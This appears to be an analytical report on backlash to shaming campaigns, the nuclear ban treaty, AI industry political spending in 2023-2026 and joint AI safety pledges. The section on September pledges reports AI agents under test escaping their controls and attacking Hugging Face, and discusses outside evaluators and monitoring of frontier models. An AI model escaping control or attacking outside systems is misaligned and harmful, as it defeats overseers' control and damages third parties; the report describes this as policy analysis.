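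Jack Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, puts more weight on emotion. When outsiders condemn a society's customs, its members may feel despised by the critics and respond with anger or denial. According to the Saltzman Institute's summary of the article, religious and political elites can then answer with a traditional morality of their own. If they build a popular movement around it, the critics may end up further from their goal than when they started. Snyder's article is mainly a theoretical argument based on existing research about groups and emotions, so it is more useful for understanding how a backlash could happen than for estimating how often one does.

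In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argues that China's authoritarian government publicises foreign criticism when it can present it as an attack on the nation. He supports this with a study of Chinese state media and with survey experiments in which criticism from the United States could make people defend their country's record. If he is right, governments create some of the defiance themselves, and a campaign's effect depends partly on who tells the public about it.

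These explanations fit the nuclear case only partly. If Terman is right, the Western powers should listen most to friendly governments. The United States and Britain did accept Austria's invitation to Vienna, but they had refused to go to Oslo, although Norway was a NATO ally. Western leaders also have little to gain by defying criticism from Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which are hardly rivals. There is little sign of the popular backlash that Snyder describes, probably because most people in the nuclear-armed states have heard little about the treaty.

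Research on shaming also mostly explains why one government resists, rather than why rivals would resist together. The five powers believed they needed their weapons and would very likely have rejected a ban however politely other states proposed it. Anger at their critics may have affected the tone of their statements, but it isn't needed to explain their decision.

### What official arguments did to American support

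Campaigners hope that voters in democracies will eventually push their governments towards disarmament. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested how well support for the treaty holds up when people hear arguments against it. They surveyed 1,219 Americans in August 2019. A control group heard no opposing argument. Three other groups each read a different US government argument against the treaty, and a fifth was told about the views of a social group.

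Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, reproduced the main results, and calculated the effects for women and men separately. The table shows by how many percentage points each message raised or lowered support for joining the treaty. Without any message, about 72% of women and 58% of men were in favour.

| Message | Everyone | Women | Men |
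|---|---|---|---|
| America needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| The treaty would undermine the NPT | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Cue about a social group's views | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

The arguments about security and enforcement were clearly effective. The effect of the NPT argument is less certain, because its standard error of 4.4 points puts it on the edge of statistical significance. Daarstad and colleagues write that this argument made men more likely to support the treaty, but the 2.9-point change is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. The women's larger responses are more convincing, though the original researchers had not planned to compare the sexes.

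None of the messages had much effect on people's general opposition to nuclear weapons. People can apparently want a world without the weapons and still turn against a particular treaty after reading a short argument. That makes it easier for a government to oppose the treaty without political consequences.

The experiment measured people's reactions immediately after a single message, with no campaigner there to answer it. It tested the American government's arguments, not a joint statement by the five powers, so it does not show whether rivals are more persuasive when they speak together. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023), in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, ask whether the results would be different since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its repeated nuclear threats.

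Even strong public support may not be enough to make a government join the treaty. The same researchers found that about 75% of people in Japan wanted their country to join, according to Chugoku Shimbun's *75% of Japan’s public backs TPNW, in poll by U.S. researchers* (2021). The Japanese government, which relies on American nuclear protection, still opposed the treaty.

### The first review conference

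The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. China did so even though Xi, speaking at Shenzhen less than two weeks earlier, had called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and for their destruction. The boycott included four states that had never joined the five powers' statements, but the nine could have stayed away without coordinating.

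The treaty had 75 members by then, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports the UN General Assembly president's warning that strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it. They also urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, because of the risks of using artificial intelligence in command and warning systems.

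ICAN's Melissa Parke argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had just expanded its law on compensation for victims of its own tests. The timing fits her claim, but veterans and other victims had been making demands of both countries for decades before the treaty existed. If the conference did help, it led Britain and France to make separate concessions about the damage from past tests, but none about the weapons they still have.

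## AI companies in American politics, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have not agreed on how to respond to people who warn about their technology, unlike the five recognised nuclear powers, which all rejected the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Several AI developers' chief executives signed one of the best-known warnings, and in the 2026 elections money from the AI industry funded both sides of the fight over regulation.

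### The warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter about AI in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

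In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They publicly agreed with their critics about the danger, unlike the cigarette executives who had jointly denied the first reports linking smoking to cancer. But the statement contained no demands, so signing it required almost no sacrifice.

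In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Leading researchers and public figures from the left and right signed the new statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

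Street protests about extinction stayed small. PauseAI, an international campaign group, held its largest march in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Campaigns against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, drew far more people that year, mostly local residents who objected to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them.

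### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. California could also have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The bill was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about AI's risks.

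| Company or investor | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and said Congress should set such rules |
| Google and Meta | Opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed it and campaigned against it |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Musk publicly supported it |

The bill threatened every large developer, which is one condition that might lead a group to unite. Most of the industry opposed it, but the developers did not unite against it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, so signing it was a poor predictor of how a company would respond to a binding rule.

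Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar safety policies by then, so the possibility that Anthropic expected lower compliance costs than its competitors does not explain the split very well. Anthropic also used its influence to weaken the bill, and one amendment it requested limited California's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

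### Leading the Future

On 25 August 2025, a group of investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by more than $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) names the first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The founders said in the launch announcement that they wanted the network to be the AI industry's "political and policy center of gravity" (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025).

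The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, can pay for policy advertisements without disclosing its donors, according to HR NEWS (2026). The strategists Zac Moffatt, a Republican, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, run the network.

Vlasto also worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was the model for Leading the Future. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in a California Senate primary and $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency. Their advertisements focused on the issues voters in each race cared about and rarely dealt with cryptocurrency.

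The strategy depends on deterrence. If a few critics lose their seats after a fund attacks them, other legislators may avoid the subject without the fund spending money against them. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the newspaper that members of both parties feared a repeat of Fairshake. A fund's record of wins and losses can therefore understate its influence.

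Most of the money came from four people. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. These gifts total $75 million, more than half of the $140 million the network had announced as committed. This resembles the case in the worked example where a large player pays because it gains so much, and smaller ones benefit without paying.

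Leading the Future was a defensive alliance, and its donors gave large sums, but it united investors more than it united AI developers. OpenAI's president donated, but the company did not. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which also stood to gain from lighter regulation, are not among the main named donors.

### Whether bills or campaigners prompted it

The network's founders talked mostly about laws. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025), the network planned to target regulation it considered unnecessary. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, gave another reason, calling AI "a race with China" that America could lose with the wrong policies (CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*).

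State laws soon became the main theme. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI prepared an advertising campaign in October 2025 for federal rather than state regulation. In November the network announced a $10 million campaign urging Congress to override state laws, which Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) calls a patchwork.

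The network's leaders also criticised people who raise alarm about AI, though the clearest examples are from several months after the launch. In January 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto warned lawmakers not to be distracted by "demagoguery". In February their spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the network would not surrender America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". By then the network had an organised opponent, so these remarks are weak evidence of what its founders were thinking in August.

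The network's founders cited both state bills and alarmists, but the timing also suggests that the bills came first and mattered more. The network launched less than two months after the US Senate voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, while legislators in California and New York were working on safety bills. It launched two months before the superintelligence statement and well before the largest data-centre campaigns, so neither can have caused it.

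Campaigners could still have been an indirect cause, since they had co-sponsored SB 1047 and supported later bills. Knowing what the founders discussed in private would help settle this. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, which reproduces a Wikipedia entry, mentions talks before the launch between McCune and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, but not what they discussed.

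### Public First and Anthropic

Within half a year, the defensive alliance had prompted the creation of a well-funded opponent. The former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter oversight of AI. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that the attempt to repeat the crypto industry's campaign "means that we have to engage", and called Leading the Future the "forcing function".

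Public First has the same structure as its rival, with a nonprofit called Public First Action and separate super PACs for each party. It wants leading developers to disclose more about their systems, supports export controls on advanced chips, and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws.

In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action. Scripps News later found that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

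The developers had no common position before Anthropic supported Public First, so its support was not a defection, but it made their disagreement much more expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI had written conflicting letters about a California bill in 2024, and by 2026 OpenAI's president and Anthropic were financing opposing sides in the same elections.

Meta set up its own committees, separate from Leading the Future. Particle News' *AI Backers Launch $100 Million Election Drive as Meta Forms California PAC* identifies one of them as Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta planned to give it $20 million and to put another $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project for state races elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times. Meta wanted much the same from legislators as Leading the Future did but kept control of its own money, so their similar lobbying can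 make them look more closely allied than they were.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. As a member of the New York State Assembly, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan.

Think Big's advertisements hardly dealt with AI. They attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the federal immigration authorities, which were deeply unpopular with Democratic voters. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, had helped fund the attacks.

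Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put the combined total at $21.3 million, based on federal filings. In February, the Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic's employees had also given Bores's campaign $168,500.

On 23 June Bores came second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%. The governor and the retiring congressman backed Lasher, and a super PAC funded by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, so Leading the Future's advertisements were only one possible reason for Bores's defeat. Bores claimed that the advertisements had helped to raise AI as an issue.

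The result also helped Leading the Future less than it seemed to, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The network may have wanted to frighten other legislators. The race showed them that it could spend $8 million against a critic, but also that the critic might then receive nearly twice as much from the other side. In June another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, launched to oppose groups like Leading the Future.

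### Brockman's second gift

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). At the end of September 2026, after they had given half of it, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest. He said the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

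*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses leaked messages from OpenAI's internal chat system to trace the decision to pressure from inside the company. According to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, employees warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to competitors such as Anthropic. NDTV Profit reports that the pushback came after the Bores race.

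These messages are unusually good evidence of a motive because employees wrote them for colleagues, not for the press. They also show that competition for staff, which hardly figured in the tobacco and oil cases, can weaken an alliance. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, some of whom share the campaigners' worries, so a company that joins a defensive alliance may lose staff to one that stays out. German drug companies had a similar experience in the dispute over genetic engineering.

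In mid-October, Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How much the networks spent

Published totals differ widely, mainly because the counters measured different things.

| Source and counter | What was counted | Amount |
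|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's election spending | At least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit, from Public First's own figures | Public First's election spending | More than $63 million |
| Stan, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge, from federal filings | Both networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million |
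| UA.News, from TechCrunch | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | $27.38 million |
| Scripps News, from federal filings | Donations to Leading the Future | $125 million |
| Scripps News, from federal filings | Donations to Public First Action | $80 million |

NDTV Profit's figures for the two networks' spending add up to at least $117 million, compared with $79 million in Tech Influence Watch's count. State races, policy advertisements and money passed to other groups could explain some of the difference. Pledges also make the totals unclear. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the group's filings for that year.

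By every count, both networks had a great deal of money, and the side that wanted stricter rules did not have much less than the other. But in the dispute over modified crops, the companies had far more money than the activists.

### The November results

On 3 November 2026, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won their races, and two races were undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won.

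Leading the Future's success rate of about 85% is weak evidence of influence, because most of its general-election money went to candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway. Stan, citing WIRED, puts the network's general-election spending at about $10 million. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

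The network did worse in riskier races. It and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, by Stan's count (NDTV Profit reported more than $4.1 million). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 supporting each of two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both lost.

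Public First's record is hard to interpret too. It spent about a quarter of its money on Bores, who lost. But the winners it backed included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Wiener and Rutinel are likely to work on AI regulation in Congress, which may help Public First more than having several allies with little interest in the subject.

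Democrats had a very good year and won control of Congress, which makes it hard to separate either network's record from the national result. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. Graham's defeat needs explaining, since South Carolina had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024, but AI was only one of many issues in the race.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country who gained from voters' unease about data centres. One was Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate race in Ohio two years after Fairshake helped defeat him. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them.

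Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed do not share its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. The network may still get much of what it wants, because blocking a bill in Congress is far easier than passing one. Hunt noted after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

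### Why the industry's fund held back

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks withdrew from contested races because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News, Leading the Future said that money had more effect in primaries, where it could make a little-known candidate familiar and shape the candidate's views on AI. Both explanations could be true, but the network still had $34 million in late October, so it did not hold back for lack of money.

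Polls support the first explanation. In early 2026, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in the Los Angeles Times. In an NBC News poll that spring, 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. In NBC's Election Day exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

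How much AI affected votes is less clear. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But HR NEWS, writing days earlier, noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. People often call an issue important when a pollster names it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for local reasons.

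Smith found that united business lost in Congress unless it had public support. AI companies had neither unity nor public support in 2026, but Congress did not vote on a major AI law that would test his finding. The donors' actions are the best evidence of a change in the industry's alliance. Brockman and Conway withdrew when public hostility was greatest, the opposite of what the conflict-cohesion hypothesis predicts. Andreessen and Horowitz did not publicly withdraw, and Leading the Future says it will continue spending in the 2028 campaign.

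### The dispute over alarming messages

AI executives and their critics also disagree about whether anyone should be trying to alarm the public, and about whom the alarm benefits.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that an "anti-AI coalition" tests messages on the public and spreads the ones that work best. He respects people who sincerely fear that AI will cause extinction, although he disagrees with them. He objects to groups that, in his view, move on to data centres, warfare or children because warnings of extinction did not persuade enough people. He says overblown fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuels and caused millions of early deaths from air pollution, and he fears a similar mistake with AI.

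Testing messages is normal in politics, and Leading the Future chose its attacks on Bores in a similar way. An effective message can also be true, so Ng's criticism is strongest where the claims are false. He thinks, for example, that data centres do less environmental harm than the public believes.

Lehane made a related complaint in April 2026, when he said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*). A week earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and investigators found a document in which the suspect warned of human extinction. But some of the most alarming predictions had come from the industry. Amodei had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Microsoft's head of AI had predicted that it would soon automate most office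 work. Lehane wanted companies to explain instead how people would benefit from AI.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* summarises his argument as a claim that Anthropic secretly wants regulation in order to sideline its competitors. Companies sometimes support a rule because it will hurt their rivals more, as DuPont did with its smaller competitors. Rules that require staff, testing and paperwork are generally easier for a rich company to follow. But SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, so it would have spared most small companies, and Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken it. Sacks's theory would be more convincing with evidence that Anthropic had supported a rule that cost its main competitors much more than it cost Anthropic.

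In June 2026, shortly after filing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about AI systems that could design their own successors. The academic Gary Marcus said their talk of a possible slowdown came off as marketing to investors and an attempt to ease public hostility.

Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, thinks talk of extinction protects the whole AI industry. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts AI executives, who directed attention to a future harm, with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel and asked for more research into a present one. In 2023 European politicians were debating discrimination and deepfakes, but by September the President of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary American rules. She later pushed to weaken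 the EU's AI Act.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that concern about existential risk brought governments closer to the industry, and that most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary.

Kayser-Bril relies mainly on the order of events and has no internal documents like those that exposed the cigarette companies. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 placed extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which would be surprising if extinction talk had been a successful distraction. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Politicians have less time than voters, though, and might still neglect one problem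 for another.

### Which warnings move the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

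Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Each message appeared about three times per person. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health result was less reliable because one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average.

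The scores are relative, so existential risk could come last and still persuade some people. Participants only chose between sentences and did not have to sign or do anything. In separate focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, since they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Strong concern may therefore lead to less campaigning than the ranking suggests.

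A British experiment also found the extinction message weak, but the other messages ranked in a different order. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group, reported on 3,467 adults who had read about various harms from AI. On its scale of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The most effective message may therefore differ between countries.

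These studies measure how the public responds to a message, not how the targets respond. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns about immediate harms could provoke powerful interests to organise against them and to dismiss the worry as a moral panic, but they did not test this. The 2026 elections offer only rough evidence. Leading the Future formed when state bills were the main threat, before concern about data centres peaked. As that more concrete concern spread, the network spent little on contested races and lost two of its donors. If concrete messages did provoke companies to organise, the effect was too weak to keep those donors in the alliance.

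## Joint safety bodies and pledges among AI companies

AI companies and investors funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections, but several of the same companies were cooperating on safety. For three years this cooperation committed them to very little. It became more ambitious in September 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computers during tests. By December Anthropic had independent evaluators working inside the company, but developers still had no public agreement to slow down.

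### The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the four companies wanted to support safety research, identify good practices, share what they learned with governments and one another, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Members had to show a "strong commitment" to safety, but the founders did not say how they would measure it or what would happen to a member that fell short.

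The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction two months earlier, so the warnings of that spring may have encouraged them to found the Forum. Governments were probably a more immediate influence. IT World Canada's *Google, Microsoft form group to create best practices for emerging AI models* reports that only a week earlier, seven AI companies had promised the White House that outsiders would test their new systems. The founders' announcement refers to work by the American and British governments, the EU and the G7, but not to the open letters.

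MediaNama's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI collaborate to establish ‘Frontier Model Forum’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested early on that the companies were regulating themselves to discourage government regulation. One person Confino (2023) interviewed for Fortune thought it was up to policymakers to avoid lax rules that the industry had virtually co-written.

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum has also published papers on how developers test for dangerous capabilities. This work is probably useful, but the Forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model or inspect its laboratories the way the Institute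 of Nuclear Power Operations inspects reactors.

In December 2023 Meta and IBM founded a rival group, the AI Alliance, with about fifty companies, universities and research organisations. It promoted open models, which anyone can download and modify. None of the Forum's four founders was among its first members. A developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, so rules that require developers to keep control of their models would hurt open developers most. Two alliances with different commercial interests therefore formed after the warnings of 2023, though their membership overlapped because Meta belonged to both within six months.

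### From the July incident to the September pledges

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the incident a wake-up call for the industry and reports that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

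That month employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. After the incidents, dozens of companies also signed a joint letter on cyber defence, warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread attacks by AI. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that they asked governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI. The companies acted together, but mainly to ask governments to act, and some of them sell AI that such funding could pay for.

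On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies improve their own models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the July incident had shown what a group of uncontrolled agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over "the entire internet".

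Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to slow down and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. His proposal is much weaker than Amodei's because it would not have prevented the July incident, which happened during internal testing, mostly with an unreleased OpenAI model.

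Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. Meta had not promised to slow down with the others, so its refusal broke no promise, but it gave the others a reason not to slow down either.

### What Anthropic and others had done by December

Anthropic went furthest in carrying out the pledge on evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly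 challenge.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which was reviewing part of a company report on biological and chemical weapons, needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on.

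Evaluators tried to set conditions soon after the pledges. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for full editorial control and said no payment should depend on an evaluator's findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations, which would make it harder for the company to choose one friendly reviewer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months.

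The companies still choose who evaluates them, and even a fully independent evaluator may miss a danger. Researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that test results often do not predict how a system will behave in the real world. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the results become less accurate as systems become more complex. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the pledges may achieve little if the findings do not influence a company's decisions about what to develop.

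Embedding evaluators is a more serious commitment than signing a letter, but it does not yet amount to a strong safety alliance. Anthropic answers to METR and to its own promises, but the companies have no agreed way to punish each other for breaking a pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes Anthropic's further steps as voluntary and unilateral, and presents limits on the pace of development as a principle for future legislation.

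In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's example is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes other companies will copy its safer practices in a "race to the top", and says this works best if Anthropic leads the market. Mowshowitz objects that trying to lead also speeds up the development of dangerous systems, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

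### Whether campaigners, employees or incidents brought the companies together

Outside campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023, but the companies acted only later, so campaigning alone was probably not enough. Amodei now writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models.

The July incident better explains the timing, and Amodei names it as one of his two reasons, but the idea predates it. In June Anthropic had already written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). That month it also called for mandatory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The incident seems to have made Anthropic's existing position more urgent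 and made it easier for OpenAI to agree.

Employees probably contributed too. Their letter came before Amodei's essay, which links to it. Shortly before the essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Altman said slowing down had been a main subject of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Staff pressure also helped persuade OpenAI's president to withdraw his second super PAC gift later that month, so such pressure could plausibly have affected safety policy too.

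Amodei says this pressure works partly through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this account, and Mowshowitz suspects that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them in order to fit in at Anthropic.

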